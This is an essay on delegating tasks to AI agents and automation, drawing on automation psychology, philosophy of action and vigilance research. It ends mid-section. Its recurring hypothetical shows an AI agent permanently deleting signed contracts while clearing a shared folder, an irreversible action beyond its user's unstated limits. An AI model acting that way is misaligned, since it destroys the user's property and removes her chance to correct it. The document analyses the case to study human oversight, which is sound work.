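# Delegating action to machines: human attention, skill and intent under automation

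## What is left for a person to do when a machine takes over a task?

Delegation means handing a task to another agent or to a machine while remaining the person the work is for. It often goes unnoticed because it is so ordinary. Passi and Singh (2026), in *The Oversight Fallacy*, a primer from the research institute Data & Society, mention drivers who rely on seatbelts and airbags for safety and on a navigation app for directions. The newest things people delegate to are AI agents, which are AI systems that use software tools to carry out many steps towards a goal someone has given them. An agent can visit websites, run code, edit documents and delete files while the person who started it does something else.

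People who delegate a task usually keep some part in it. They set the goal, they may watch, and they step in if something goes wrong. Psychologists and engineers have studied that remaining part for decades, mostly in control rooms and cockpits. Philosophers of action have studied the related question of what makes a piece of behaviour somebody's own action. Both bodies of work bear on whether the result of a delegated task is still what the person intended, and still theirs, once they have stopped attending to it. A person's intent here includes both the goal they state and the limits they would insist on if asked, many of which they never think to mention.

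### Handing over the doing, handing over the choosing

Suppose an office worker wants to free some space in a folder her team shares. She could look through it and drag files to the bin one at a time, using the computer as a tool that moves each file only when she decides it should. Or she could write a rule that deletes any file nobody has opened for two years, and let the computer apply it overnight. She has then delegated an action, because she chose the procedure and the computer carries it out.

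Or she could tell an AI agent to "clear the old files from the shared folder" and go home. The agent then has to decide what "old" means, whether clearing means deleting or archiving, and whether a colleague's files count. She meant the drafts from finished projects. The signed contracts are older than any of those drafts, and she would have objected at once to losing them, but she didn't mention them because she didn't think of them.

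In this last case she has handed over discretion, which Passi and Singh define as the judgement involved in deciding what procedure to follow. They distinguish it from action, the performance of the task. Agents are built with a similar division. A language model interprets the goal and turns it into a plan, and a layer of tools then executes the plan. Mistakes can enter at either step, and Passi and Singh call the resulting difference between what was requested and what was done the goal-plan-execution gap. Mittal, Neville and colleagues (2026) argue in *Babysitting AI Agents* that handing over discretion is unavoidable, since people delegate through short instructions that leave most of the method open. That seems right, because an instruction that fixed every step would take about as long to write as the task takes to do.

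The boundary is still a matter of degree. A navigation app chooses among routes, but the driver knows the criterion it uses and sees every turn. Even the two-year rule leaves something unspecified, because a programmer decided what counts as opening a file. The useful question in each case is how much remains to be decided after the person has given the instruction.

The consequences of a bad choice also matter. In *Intelligent AI Delegation*, a framework from Google DeepMind, Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026) treat delegation as a transfer of authority and responsibility as well as a division of work. They classify cases by factors including how much autonomy the recipient has, how closely the delegator monitors it, and how reversible the effects are. They consider deleting a database irreversible, unlike drafting an email, so it calls for stricter safeguards. The office worker has given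 the agent wide autonomy and arranged no monitoring. She has also let it decide whether to archive the files or delete them, which determines whether anyone can reverse the outcome.

### Stages and levels of automation

*A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) provides a standard way to describe how much of a task a machine has taken over. It divides the task into four functions: acquiring information, analysing it, selecting a decision or action, and implementing the action. A designer can automate each function to any degree between fully manual and fully automatic, and the degree can differ between functions in the same system. The table applies this scheme to three machines; the placements are illustrative and do not come from the paper.

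| Stage | Thermostat | Autopilot holding a course | AI agent clearing the folder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gathering information | Automatic: reads one temperature | Mostly automatic: sensors supply heading, height and speed, while the pilots also listen to controllers | Automatic: lists the files, reads dates and contents |
| Analysing it | Automatic: compares the reading with the set temperature | Shared: the autopilot computes the deviation from the course, the pilots assess weather and traffic | Automatic: infers which files count as old |
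| Deciding | Automatic: a fixed rule with two outcomes | Shared: the pilots select course and height, the autopilot selects the corrections | Automatic, unless the agent has to ask before deleting |
| Acting | Automatic: switches the heating | Automatic: moves the control surfaces | Automatic: deletes, moves or archives |

The thermostat and the agent come out almost alike, even though the agent has a great deal of room for choice and the thermostat has none. This is because the scheme records who performs each stage, but not how much discretion the performer has. A description of any delegated task therefore needs to include both the level of automation at each stage and the amount of discretion. Users can sometimes adjust the level of automation. Passi and Singh note, for instance, that builders let users require permission before an agent deletes a file, which returns part of the decision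 to a person.

Parasuraman and colleagues argued that automation changes people's work rather than simply reducing it, and can add new coordination tasks. They therefore made the effects on human performance the primary test of a proposed level of automation, and put the machine's reliability and the consequences of its errors among the secondary ones. How well their scheme forecasts those effects is in dispute, so it is safer to use for describing automation than for predicting how it affects people. Jamieson and Skraaning, replying to a critique by Kaber, agree that models of this kind may not describe how operators behave in complex systems, and that the models' predictions often don't match real-life observations. Agents complicate the scheme further because they revise their plans when they meet errors, and so pass through its four stages many times.

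### Bainbridge's ironies

In *Ironies of Automation*, Lisanne Bainbridge (1983), a psychologist at University College London, argued that the work automation leaves to a person is very often work that nobody can do. She was writing about process industries, with some examples from aviation, four years after the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. According to Strauch (2017), in *Ironies of Automation: Still Unresolved After All These Years*, the finding that operator error had contributed to that accident led managers, designers and regulators to call for removing human operators from such systems. Bainbridge gave reasons to expect that removing them would go badly.

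She argues that a designer who thinks operators are unreliable will automate every task he can. The operator keeps the tasks the designer cannot think how to automate, and may end up with "an arbitrary collection of tasks" that nobody planned as a job. Most of the job is monitoring the automatic system and, when it fails, taking over or calling someone who can.

A person may still have to take over from the machine. An experienced operator moves a process to a new level smoothly, with very few adjustments, while an inexperienced one repeatedly overshoots and corrects. They differ in the timing and size of their adjustments, and Bainbridge held that these refinements deteriorate without use. An expert who has spent years watching a machine may therefore be a novice again. He also takes over when something has already gone wrong and the process needs unusual actions, so he ought to be more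 skilled and less burdened than average.

The operator also needs to know how the plant behaves. People learn this by acting on the plant and seeing the effects, and Bainbridge doubted that classroom teaching could replace that experience. She reported a worry that the automated plants of her day relied on the skills of former manual operators, which later generations could not be expected to have. Besides this general knowledge, an operator needs a current picture of the process. Manual operators would come into the control room a quarter to half an hour before their shift to build one up, but someone responding to a sudden failure has to act with a much less complete picture.

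Monitoring a machine is hard to sustain. Bainbridge, citing vigilance experiments published by Mackworth in 1950, wrote that even a highly motivated person cannot watch a display for more than about half an hour when very little happens on it. An alarm can detect problems instead, but then someone has to notice when the alarm is broken. Plants had tried to keep operators attentive by making them keep a log, but she observed that people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

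The last part of the argument applies even to an operator who never tires or loses a skill. The computer has the job because it decides faster than a person, takes more into account and applies more exact criteria, so no one can check each decision as it is made. The operator can only judge whether the decisions look acceptable, and if human judgement was too poor to make them, it is hard to see why it should be good enough to approve them. Bainbridge called this "an impossible task", which is too strong for some kinds of work, because checking an answer can be much easier than finding it. Tomašev and colleagues make verifiability another of their axes. A mathematical proof lends itself to automatic checking, while open-ended research needs expensive human review. The shared folder is between these two cases, because anyone can see that it is emptier, but only someone who knows what was there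 before can tell whether the right files were removed.

Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need a person to step in, may need the greatest investment in training the people on standby.

This is best treated as a claim to be tested, because Bainbridge ran no experiment in the paper. She combined other people's findings with observation, including of one plant where the operators switched the process to manual on the night shift unless management was present. Experiments on monitoring and studies of skill loss could overturn her assumptions about attention and practice without removing the difficulty of checking a superior machine. She also wrote that where shutting down is simple and cheap, the machine should just shut itself down; the trouble comes with processes that cannot stop, such as an aircraft in the air. An agent in a shared folder can stop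 at any moment, but stopping does not restore what it has already deleted.

Strauch, who had retired from the US National Transportation Safety Board, counted about 1,800 works citing her argument by late 2016 and used accidents to argue that the problems she raised were still unresolved. Accidents are good evidence that people fail in the ways she described but poor evidence of how often, since nobody investigates the flights on which automation prevented a mistake. A US Federal Aviation Administration design standard nonetheless requires that users have an active role at every level of automation, on the grounds that awareness of a system "cannot be sustained passively". Passi and Singh apply the idea to AI agents and suggest that one that works correctly most of the time can be harder to oversee than an unreliable one, because its users grow complacent.

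### Whitehead's case for not thinking

Whitehead (1911) took the opposite view in *Introduction to Mathematics*, some seventy years before Bainbridge's paper. He called the advice to cultivate the habit of thinking about what we are doing a "profoundly erroneous truism". Civilisation advances, he wrote, by "extending the number of important operations which we can perform without thinking about them". He compared acts of thought to cavalry charges, which are limited in number, need fresh horses, and should be made only at decisive moments.

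Hales (2024), in *A review of Alfred North Whitehead's "Introduction to Mathematics"*, reads Whitehead's remark as foretelling the rise of automation, though the chapter it comes from is about notation. Whitehead pointed out that before Arabic numerals reached Europe, even dividing whole numbers required the highest mathematical ability, and that by his day compulsory schooling had taught it to whole populations. A good notation spares the brain unnecessary work and frees it for harder problems.

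Notation is a favourable example, though, because someone doing long division follows fixed steps by hand and can check any line. She saves herself thought without delegating any discretion, and arguably without delegating anything. Applying the same reasoning to a machine that selects the steps itself requires a further argument.

Even Bainbridge's paper offers some support for that further argument. She reports a study by Johannsen and Rouse in which pilots said they planned more when the autopilot was flying during an aircraft emergency, presumably because it freed them to think about other things. In abnormal weather and similar conditions, which the autopilot was handling, they reported planning less deeply. Ephrath and Young found that people controlled a single loop better by hand, but did better with an autopilot in the complex setting of a cockpit simulator. The planning results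 are self-reported, but together the two studies suggest that relief from a task helps most when a person has too much to do and when something else needs thought.

Whitehead's view implies that people who delegate will spend the attention they save on harder problems and do better overall. Bainbridge's implies that their attention will drift from the machine and return too late, and that this will be worst where the machine is most reliable. Both could be true of the same person. Their main disagreement is over whether a person will recognise the decisive moment when it comes. Whitehead assumed so, while Bainbridge gave reasons to think that someone minding a reliable machine will not. There is a little evidence against Whitehead's assumption from users of AI agents. Mittal and colleagues gave 73 experienced users descriptions of failures, and the failures they rated as most severe were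 also the ones they considered hardest to notice. These are only opinions, and the study did not test what people in fact notice.

People who hold either view can agree that an unused skill fades and still disagree about whether the loss matters. Hardly anyone today can divide in Roman numerals, and this does no harm because nobody will need to. An operator's skill still matters if the operator may have to take over from the machine. So for any particular skill, one has to find out both whether people lose it and whether they will need it again.

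Neither Whitehead nor Bainbridge wrote about intent, but both arguments have implications for it. If Whitehead is right, the office worker who no longer sorts files has more time to consider what the folder is for, and her instructions should improve. If Bainbridge is right, she will be left judging whether an outcome looks acceptable, and will accept outcomes she would never have chosen. Delegating discretion adds a difficulty, because some limits come to mind only during the work. If she had been deleting the files herself, she would have stopped when she reached a signed contract. Because she let the machine choose, she never came across the contract that would have reminded her. A defender of Whitehead can reply that she needs to remember the contracts only once, and can then write a standing rule that covers them.

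## Can an action be mine if I was not attending to it?

The office worker who told an AI agent to clear the shared folder finds the next morning that it has deleted two signed contracts along with the old drafts. When a colleague asks why she deleted the contracts, she is tempted to say that the agent did it. If her manager thanked her for clearing out the drafts, she would be slower to say so. Yet she was asleep when the agent deleted the files, and attended to neither deletion.

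A person's inattention alone can't settle whether an action is theirs, because people do many things without attending to them. They knit while talking and drive home thinking about dinner. Philosophers of action try to say what separates such actions from events that merely happen to someone. They often start from a question of Wittgenstein's, who asked what raising an arm involves beyond the arm's going up.

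### Knowing what one is doing

In *Intention* (1957), Elizabeth Anscombe held that an action is intentional when we can ask the person "Why?" to learn her reason for doing it. Her best-known example, retold in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Action*, is a man moving his arms up and down. He is moving his arms to operate a pump, operating the pump to supply water to a house, and supplying the water, which is poisoned, to kill the people inside. These are all descriptions of the same action, and he acts intentionally under each of them. If he had answered "Why?" about one of them with "I was not aware I was doing that", he would not have been acting intentionally under that description.

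The office worker can say why she is clearing the folder, but if someone asks why she is deleting contracts, she will say she didn't know she was. So on Anscombe's account she cleared the folder intentionally but did not intentionally delete the contracts. That leaves open whether she deleted them at all. Donald Davidson, whose theory of action became the standard one, thought that the unforeseen effects of what we do are also things we do. If someone flips a switch to light a room and this alerts a burglar he knew nothing about, he has alerted the burglar. By that reasoning she did delete the contracts, unintentionally. But her case differs from his because a system chose which files counted as old, whereas only wiring connects the switch to the light.

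Anscombe also held that people know what they are doing "without observation". I have to look at the board to find out what someone else is writing on it, but I know what I am writing without looking. People have much less of this knowledge about work they delegate. The office worker knows without looking that she is having the folder cleared, but to learn which files are gone, she has to open the folder or read the agent's report, just as her colleagues would.

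Her being asleep is less of a problem than it seems. Someone can be writing a letter over an evening in which she also cooks a snack and takes a break. While cooking, she does nothing towards the letter, but she is still writing it, because her intention to write it guides how the evening goes. The philosopher Kevin Falvey calls this the openness of the progressive. Attention can therefore lapse for long stretches in the middle of an action. However, the letter writer does come back and finds the letter where she left it, while the agent carries on with the folder whether or not anyone comes back.

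Davidson objected that people often act intentionally without knowing that they are succeeding. A man who presses hard on his pen to make ten carbon copies may have no confidence that all ten are legible. If they are, Davidson said, he made ten copies intentionally. Some of Anscombe's defenders reply that this depends on whether he can correct his work. If he can check the copies and make more when some fail, he knows that he is making ten, because he will go on until he has them. If he gets only one attempt, as in a copying tournament, ten legible copies are too much a matter of luck to be intentional. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that this reply is contested. On this view, it matters whether the office worker's agent archives files, which lets her check and carry on, or deletes them for good, which gives her a single attempt.

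### Causes that go astray

For Davidson, a person acts for a reason when a desire and a belief together cause what she does. Suppose Larry wants a haircut and a bottle of cream soda, believes he can get both at Gus the Barber's, and goes there. Davidson argued that if Larry went for the haircut and not for the soda, the difference must be that only his desire for a haircut caused him to go.

This theory doesn't require attention, so it seems to let people who delegate count the results as their own actions. The office worker wanted more space and believed the agent would make some. This desire and belief caused her to give the instruction, which led to the deletions. But Davidson himself showed that having the right cause is not enough. He imagined a climber who is holding another man on a rope, wants to be rid of the weight and danger, and knows that loosening his hold would achieve this.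 The thought unnerves him so much that his hands loosen. His desire and belief caused him to let go, but he did not do so intentionally. In another of Davidson's cases, a man shoots at his enemy and misses, but the shot stampedes a herd of wild pigs, which trample the enemy to death.

Philosophers call these deviant causal chains, and delegation makes them easy to construct. Suppose the agent misunderstands the office worker's instruction and starts duplicating files. The folder overflows, so the company's storage system purges the oldest drafts. Those are the drafts she wanted deleted, and they were deleted because she wanted it, but her intention led to the result in the same deviant way as the gunman's.

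One remedy is to require that the result follow the person's plan. Neither the gunman's pigs nor her storage purge was part of the plan. Her plan specified very little, since she left the method to the agent, but on Michael Bratman's account of planning it can still be a plan. For Bratman, an intention settles a question, so the person can stop deliberating and fit her other plans around it. Someone who decides to spend a holiday in Daytona Beach can choose a hotel and the length of her stay later, but her choices must be consistent with each other and sufficient to get her there. People with limited time to think could hardly undertake any long project without such partial plans.

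So leaving the method open does not make the office worker's intention defective. The unusual part is that the agent, not the office worker, fills in the rest. When she completes her own plan, she does it with her other plans in mind, including the plan to keep signed contracts. The agent has only her sentence and whatever it can find in the folder. *Agency in Humans and AI* (Chai and Railton, 2025) notes that leaving the means to the system makes agents useful but also reduces human control.

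The plan requirement therefore needs loosening before it can apply to delegated work. Because she pictured no particular method of deletion, the question is whether the files were deleted in one of the ways she left open. The storage purge was not one of those ways, and neither was any method she would have forbidden if the agent had asked. This standard is vague in borderline cases, because what she left open depends partly on limits she never stated.

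Another remedy is to require that an action be sensitive to circumstances. The climber would not have adjusted to a stickier rope or to noticing a safety latch, whereas someone letting go on purpose would have. An AI agent easily meets this requirement, since it tries another route when a file turns out to be locked. But the agent makes that adjustment, and the office worker knows nothing about it.

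### The driver who does nothing

Harry Frankfurt, in "The Problem of Action" (1978), thought that causal theorists should have asked about a person's relation to a movement while it was happening, rather than about what came before it. His example, quoted at length in Di Nucci's *Action, Deviance, and Guidance* (2013), is a car coasting downhill under gravity alone. The driver is satisfied with its speed and direction and never touches anything. The car still moves under his guidance, because he "was prepared to intervene if necessary" and was in a position to do so more or less effectively. In this sense of guidance, a person can have control without using it.

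Di Nucci argues that Davidson's cases trouble us because the agents in them lack control. The climber has lost his grip, and nobody can control the stampede. He wants philosophers to stop repairing causal theories and base an account of action on control instead. He concedes that the intuition that control matters doesn't refute the causal theory by itself, since causal theorists might be able to explain that intuition in their own way.

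Of the classic accounts, Frankfurt's is the most promising for anyone who delegates, because the driver in it does nothing at all. But the driver must be prepared to intervene, and the office worker who has gone home is not. The driver must also be able to intervene effectively, which he cannot do without brakes, however alert he is. If the office worker had stayed at her desk with a working stop button and the agent's proposed deletions on the screen, the clearing would have been under her guidance even if she never pressed the button, provided the list moved slowly enough for her to read.

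Frankfurt recognised that some movements serve a purpose and correct themselves without the person guiding them. Pupils widen when the light fades, for example, but nobody would call this something a person does. In this respect the agent working overnight is closer to a widening pupil than to a coasting car, because it corrects its course towards her goal without her guiding it.

Making so much depend on an unused ability creates a difficulty. Suppose the car's brakes failed at the top of the hill without the driver knowing, and the car rolled safely to the bottom just as he wished. The journey was the same as it would have been with good brakes, so it seems odd to deny that he was guiding the car. Frankfurt himself had given a reason to find this odd in a 1969 paper, where he imagined a man who decides for himself to do something while a hidden onlooker stands ready to force him if he wavers.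 The man never wavers, so the onlooker never acts. Frankfurt concluded that the man is responsible for what he did even though he could not have done otherwise. In a separate paper, Di Nucci argues that this example no longer works if, as the guidance view holds, actions require guidance.

Separating control from responsibility can ease the conflict. Perhaps the driver deserves credit or blame for the journey whether or not his brakes worked. But if they didn't, he wasn't in control of the car, because he couldn't have stopped if a child had run into the road. Someone who relies on a machine likewise has good reason to care whether she could stop it, even on days when she doesn't need to.

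### Does every action require attention?

These accounts hardly mention attention, and Wayne Wu, a philosopher at Carnegie Mellon, thinks that is why they have trouble explaining the climber. His paper *Experts and Deviants* starts from what he calls the Many-Many Problem. A person perceives many things and could respond to each in many ways, so to do anything, she has to connect one of the things she perceives to one of the responses. Her intention makes some connections more likely than others. Attention, on his account, is the selection of a target to guide a response.

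He illustrates this with eye movements that Alfred Yarbus recorded in the 1960s. Yarbus showed people the same painting and changed only their task. Their eyes lingered on the figures when they had to remember the clothes, and went to the objects in the room when they had to remember those. When they had to estimate how long a man in the picture had been away, they looked at the faces. Their intention to do the task shaped their eye movements, though they did not plan each one.

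Deviant cases lack this kind of attention. Roderick Chisholm described a nephew who means to murder his uncle and is so agitated by the idea that he drives too fast and kills a pedestrian, who turns out to be the uncle. The intention caused the death, but the uncle's position in the road never guided the nephew's steering. The climber is a harder case because the only thing to select is his own hand. Wu believes that people attend unconsciously to the state of their bodies when they move on purpose, and that the climber's intention brings about no such selection. He accepts that many readers will object to calling this attention. His weaker claim is that the normal link from intention to selection to movement is broken, whether or not the selection counts as attention.

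Habit and skill seem to count against the view. A guest at a party takes a glass of wine from a passing tray while still talking, and she seems to do so intentionally but without attending to the glass. Wu replies in a later post, *Movements of Mind. Post 2*, that she does attend to it but doesn't notice that she does. The eyes jump one to three times a second, and each jump involves a shift of attention. People are aware of almost none of these shifts, though there can be up to 10,000 an hour.

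To allow for skill, he calls a feature of an action controlled if the person intended it, and automatic if not. One action can have features of both kinds. A beginner on the violin who wants to play middle C must also intend where to put her finger and how to hold the bow, whereas an expert intends only the note and the rest is automatic. Similarly, untrained people searching an X-ray look at whatever is conspicuous, while an anomaly automatically draws an expert radiologist's attention. Her eye movements reflect her training even though she didn't choose them.

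Philosophers still disagree about whether action strictly requires attention. Wu's *Action always involves attention* (2019) answers counterexamples from Jennings and Nanay, who had argued that some actions involve no Many-Many Problem. *Problems for Selection Problems* (2024) objects that causes outside a person's choice can make her intentional action inevitable, leaving her no alternatives to select among. Other critics accept that acting involves selection but deny that all selection is attention. Both sides allow that an action can be mine without my attending to it, if "attending" means noticing or consciously watching what I am doing.

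The argument from skill gives less support than one might expect to the claim that a delegated action is the user's own. The violinist's finger finds the string without her attention because she practised for years, and the movement serves an intention she is carrying out at that moment. The agent's choice of files comes from a company's training and one sentence from the user, and nothing the user perceives guides it. If Wu's condition is applied strictly, she controls only the typing of the instruction. A user who has spent a year correcting an agent and adding standing rules is perhaps in between, because she has shaped what it selects, though it still selects without her.

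### Acting through someone else

People also do things without making the relevant movements themselves. A client enters into a contract when her lawyer signs it for her, even if she is on a plane. Kirk Ludwig's *Proxy Agency in Collective Action* (2014) examines how one person doing something can count as another person doing it. His main example is a spokesperson. When she reads out a statement, the whole group has announced it, including members who are at home and not listening. Her words have this effect because the people concerned accept rules that give her a role and define what counts as a group announcement.

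This explains how the office worker could have cleared a folder in her sleep. It also suggests why the contracts are different. Proxies act within a remit, and a lawyer asked to let a client's house does not act for the client if she sells it. But the agent's only remit was to "clear the old files", and the contracts were old files. A human assistant might have asked, or known that nobody throws away signed contracts. Ludwig was also writing about people in institutions, where others recognise the proxy's role, and the office worker's colleagues never agreed to treat the agent's deletions as hers.

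In *Attributing Agency to Automated Systems* (2018), Sven Nyholm argued that self-driving cars and military robots exercise fairly sophisticated forms of agency but do not act on their own. People initiate, supervise and manage what these machines do, so he thought it best to regard them as collaborators working under human direction. Chai and Railton's account of current AI agents is compatible with this. They list seven capacities that make up agency, including representing one's surroundings, planning, and learning from outcomes, and treat each as a matter of degree. Today's agents have a good deal of several of these capacities, but people still set most of their goals, and the agents choose sub-goals and plans.

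Nyholm's argument is most convincing where someone actually supervises the machine, but the office worker started the clearing and did nothing to supervise it. In *Meaningful human control as reason-responsiveness*, Mecacci and Santoni de Sio (2019) raise a similar worry about a model from traffic psychology. They read the model as saying that a person controls a car as long as it responds to his general plans, manoeuvres or handling of the vehicle. A passenger who names a destination would then be in control. They think this counts people as controllers when they are holding "very loose reins". Their own account requires tracking, which means that the system responds to the relevant human reasons, and tracing, which means that its behaviour leads back to someone who understands it and their responsibility for it.

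### Fit, route and correction

Together, these accounts supply three tests for a delegated result. The result passes the test of fit if it matches what the person intended, including the limits she would have insisted on. It passes the test of route if it came about in a way she intended or left open. It passes the test of correction if she could have stepped in effectively had it been going wrong. The table applies these tests to several versions of the story.

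| What happens to the folder | Fit | Route | Correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| She drags the old drafts to the bin herself | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| The agent lists the drafts, and she reads the list and approves it | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| The agent deletes exactly the right drafts while she sleeps | Yes | Yes | No |
| The agent duplicates files by mistake, and the storage system purges the drafts | Yes | No | No |
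| The agent permanently deletes the drafts and the contracts while she sleeps | No | For the drafts only | No |
| The agent archives the drafts and the contracts while she sleeps | No, until she restores the contracts | For the drafts only | Yes, the next morning |

The accounts disagree most about the software agent that deletes exactly the right drafts overnight. Davidson and Bratman give no reason to deny that its user cleared the folder intentionally. By Frankfurt's standard, the deletions were not under her guidance, because she was neither ready nor able to intervene.

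An archer can hit a target intentionally even though she cannot correct the arrow once she has released it, so a result can be a person's own without her being able to correct it. The archer doesn't need to, because her skill has already settled where the arrow will go, apart from the effect of the wind. An agent with discretion keeps making choices after it receives an instruction, so what the person did beforehand settles less of the outcome. The more the agent has left to decide, the more the person needs to be able to correct it if the result is to stay hers, though she needs this less where the effects are trivial. Archiving helps because it lets her correct the result after the work is over, whereas Frankfurt's driver had to make corrections on the way down the hill.

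Judging correction also takes different evidence from judging fit and route, because one has to know what would have happened if something had gone wrong, not just what the person intended and what did happen. That depends on whether she would have noticed in time, understood what she saw, and still known what to do. Being prepared to intervene therefore takes more than deciding to. A driver can sincerely intend to brake while looking at his phone, or watch the road but have forgotten how the car handles without assistance. If Bainbridge was right about attention and unused skill, many people who think they are coasting drivers are closer to being passengers. They can't find out which they are by reflecting on the concept of action.

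### Feeling in control

Psychologists call the feeling of controlling one's actions and, through them, events in the world the "sense of agency". Researchers measure it directly by asking people to rate it, and indirectly through an effect called intentional binding. When someone presses a key on purpose and an effect follows, the interval between the two seems shorter than it does after a similar but involuntary movement. Researchers usually interpret a shorter perceived interval as a sign of a stronger sense of agency.

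In *Automation Technology and Sense of Control* (2012), Berberian, Sarrazin and colleagues used both measures to study what happens as an autopilot takes over more of a task. Their 13 participants came from the French aerospace laboratory and had no particular expertise in controlling aircraft. Each supervised a simulated flight. When another aircraft appeared on the flight path, the system marked it with a red circle. The response had three steps: choosing a new heading, setting it with a scroll wheel and engaging it with a button. With the least automation, the participant did all three. At the next level, the system chose the heading and the participant set and engaged it. At the third, the system also set the heading, and the participant only pressed the button. With full automation, the participant just watched.

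A message showing whether the conflict was resolved appeared 750, 1,500 or 2,250 milliseconds after the command took effect. Participants estimated this delay on a scale from zero to three seconds. They completed nine trials at each level of automation, three for each delay, and then rated from 0 to 3 how strongly they felt they had caused the manoeuvre.

The more the system did, the longer the delay seemed and the less people felt they had caused the manoeuvre. Both effects were large, with a partial eta squared of 0.69 for the time estimates and 0.79 for the ratings. This statistic estimates the share of variation that a factor accounts for once the other factors are set aside. Within individual participants the two measures were closely related, with an average correlation of −0.84. The results differed even among the three of the four levels at which participants pressed the same button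 to start the manoeuvre. Berberian and colleagues concluded that choosing and preparing an action, as well as triggering it, contribute to the sense of agency. If so, someone who only approves a machine's choice would feel less like the author of the resulting action than someone who made the choice, even though nothing happens without that approval.

The time estimates are harder to interpret than the ratings. Automation did not significantly affect them at the shortest delay. The paper's explanation, that binding occurs within a window that depends on the task, may be right, but it was proposed after the result was known. Each step up in automation also removed some effort, which could affect how people judge time. Under full automation, participants had no keypress to time from and used a light and a sound instead. The ratings and time estimates both changed steadily with automation, so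 they would correlate even if automation affected them for unrelated reasons.

Other researchers doubt that binding measures agency at all. In *Intentional Binding Without Intentional Action* (2019), Suzuki, Lush and colleagues used virtual reality to match what people perceived when they acted and when they did not, and found equally strong binding in both conditions. They suggest that people perceive events as closer together in time when they take one to have caused the other, whoever or whatever the cause. If so, the time estimates in the flight simulator may have little to do with whether people felt in control. This objection doesn't apply to the ratings, but those came from only 13 people, who each gave one rating per level.

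Neither measure would settle the test of correction, because feeling in control does not always match being able to intervene. Berberian and colleagues note that people's judgements of agency often don't match their actual control when the situation is ambiguous. They left it to later work to determine whether systems that produce a stronger sense of agency also produce better performance.

In *Agency modulates interactions with automation technologies*, Le Goff, Rey and colleagues designed two experiments to test whether telling operators what a system is about to do could restore their sense of control and also raise their acceptance of the system and their performance. The performance measure matters because operators could feel more in control without being any better able to intervene. Notice that comes early enough for an operator to object gives her a real chance to correct the system,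 but later notice may still make the outcome feel expected and so increase her sense of control.

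## Why does attention lapse when the machine works well?

A person can correct a machine's mistake only if she notices it soon enough. Suppose the office worker stays at her desk this time, with a stop button beside her. The agent lists each file shortly before deleting it, and she watches the list. The first 900 choices are correct, but the next file is a signed contract that should be kept.

She could miss it in several ways. She may have become worse at spotting contracts because she has been watching for so long, which psychologists call the vigilance decrement. She may have turned to her email because the agent has been right so far, which is automation complacency if she checks the agent less than its failures warrant. Or she may read the contract's name and let it pass because the agent picked it. Accepting a machine's output in place of one's own search or judgement is called automation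 bias.

### Mackworth's clock

During the Second World War, British airborne radar operators searched the Bay of Biscay for German submarines. They were well trained and had good reason to try hard, but they missed more signals the longer they watched. The Royal Air Force asked the psychologist Norman Mackworth to study the problem, and he published his first results in 1948.

Shalev's *Mackworth's clock is still ticking* describes the test Mackworth built. A six-inch pointer moved round a blank white face, one step every second. It skipped a step 12 times in 20 minutes, or about once in every hundred movements, and the participant had to report each skip. Some participants watched for an hour, some for two hours, and some for two half-hours with a half-hour break between them.

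People missed more skips after the first half-hour and did not recover while the watch continued. The National Academies' *Vigilance and Target Detection*, a chapter written for the US Army's tank crews, reports that accuracy fell by about 10 per cent after 30 minutes, then declined more slowly over the rest of the two hours. In later experiments, at least half of the eventual loss came within the first 15 minutes. But people also miss signals when they are fresh. *The vigilance decrement* (2025), a historical review, reproduces curves from three early laboratories that show detection rates starting between about 67 and 85 per cent and ending between just over 50 and 75 per cent.

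After a half-hour break, Mackworth's participants did as well as they had at the start. Another group watched the clock while waiting for a telephone call. They did worse overall, but improved sharply an hour in, when the caller urged them to try harder. Mackworth gave another group a second display, which showed an aircraft that would enter a danger zone after an hour. He told them to be on high alert then and to expect more signals, but this made no difference to their performance.

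### Why watchers miss more

A watcher may miss more signals because she has become less able to tell them from ordinary events, or because she has to be surer before she reports one. In the early 1960s researchers began to separate these causes with signal detection theory, in which the first is a fall in sensitivity and the second is a stricter criterion. A count of misses can't distinguish them, because misses increase either way, but false alarms increase if only her sensitivity falls and decrease if only her criterion becomes stricter.

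The first results conflicted. According to *The vigilance decrement*, Broadbent and Gregory concluded in 1963 that watchers became stricter, while Jane Mackworth and Taylor found in the same year that sensitivity fell. In 1969 Baddeley and Colquhoun showed people a row of six discs every two seconds and asked them to report any row with one slightly larger disc. The share of such rows ranged from 2 to 36 per cent. Sensitivity stayed level through the session, while the criterion became a little stricter, especially when larger discs were rare.

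Watchers can have good reason to become stricter about what counts as a signal. The National Academies chapter suggests that they may be learning how rare signals are. Someone who expects one contract in every ten files will look twice at any doubtful name, whereas someone who has just seen 900 drafts needs more convincing. The second person is right about the odds but will miss more contracts as a result. The chapter attributes true losses of sensitivity only to very demanding tasks, such as those with faint signals or a fast stream of events.

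Jerison and Pickett raised another possibility in 1963, that the watcher may stop attending for a while. When she looks away or daydreams, she reports nothing, so her hits and false alarms both fall. This pattern is hard to distinguish in the data from a stricter criterion combined with lower sensitivity.

Researchers also disagree about whether the decline occurs because watching uses up a limited mental capacity or because the task demands so little that people's minds wander. Grier et al. (2003) defend the first explanation, noting that vigilance tasks impose a substantial workload and that people who do them report worse moods, restlessness, fatigue and headaches. This is only weak evidence for depletion, since boredom is also unpleasant.

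Experiments that change the task are more informative, though they don't all point the same way. Several of those in the National Academies chapter favour depletion. People detect fewer signals when ordinary events come faster, even if the proportion of signals stays the same. Fisk and Schneider had people practise a detection task for several hundred trials, until they could do it automatically, and found that their performance then held steady throughout the watch. But Adams and his colleagues had people monitor between 6 and 36 sources at once for several hours, and found little or no decline, although people missed signals throughout. If watching drained a limited capacity, that task should have drained it quickly. Mackworth's telephone call is also hard to explain by depletion, because a few words of encouragement should not restore a drained capacity, though they could bring back a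 wandering mind.

Both accounts are probably right about some tasks. Watching an agent list a hundred files a minute is like watching the fast streams of events that wear people down, while an autopilot on a calm night leaves a pilot with little to do. Sharpe (2025) argues in *The Sustained Attention Paradox* that continuous attention is impossible whatever a person's expertise or motivation, and points out that even military personnel and experienced meditators have lapses. But this doesn't show how often people lapse, and Fisk and Schneider's result suggests that practice can make a difference in some tasks.

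### When there is other work to do

Most of Mackworth's participants only had to watch. People who delegate usually have other work to do, and making time for it is a large part of why they delegate. Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993), in *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, studied this situation by having 40 people use a flight simulation on a personal computer. Participants steered and managed fuel by hand while an automated system monitored the gauges.

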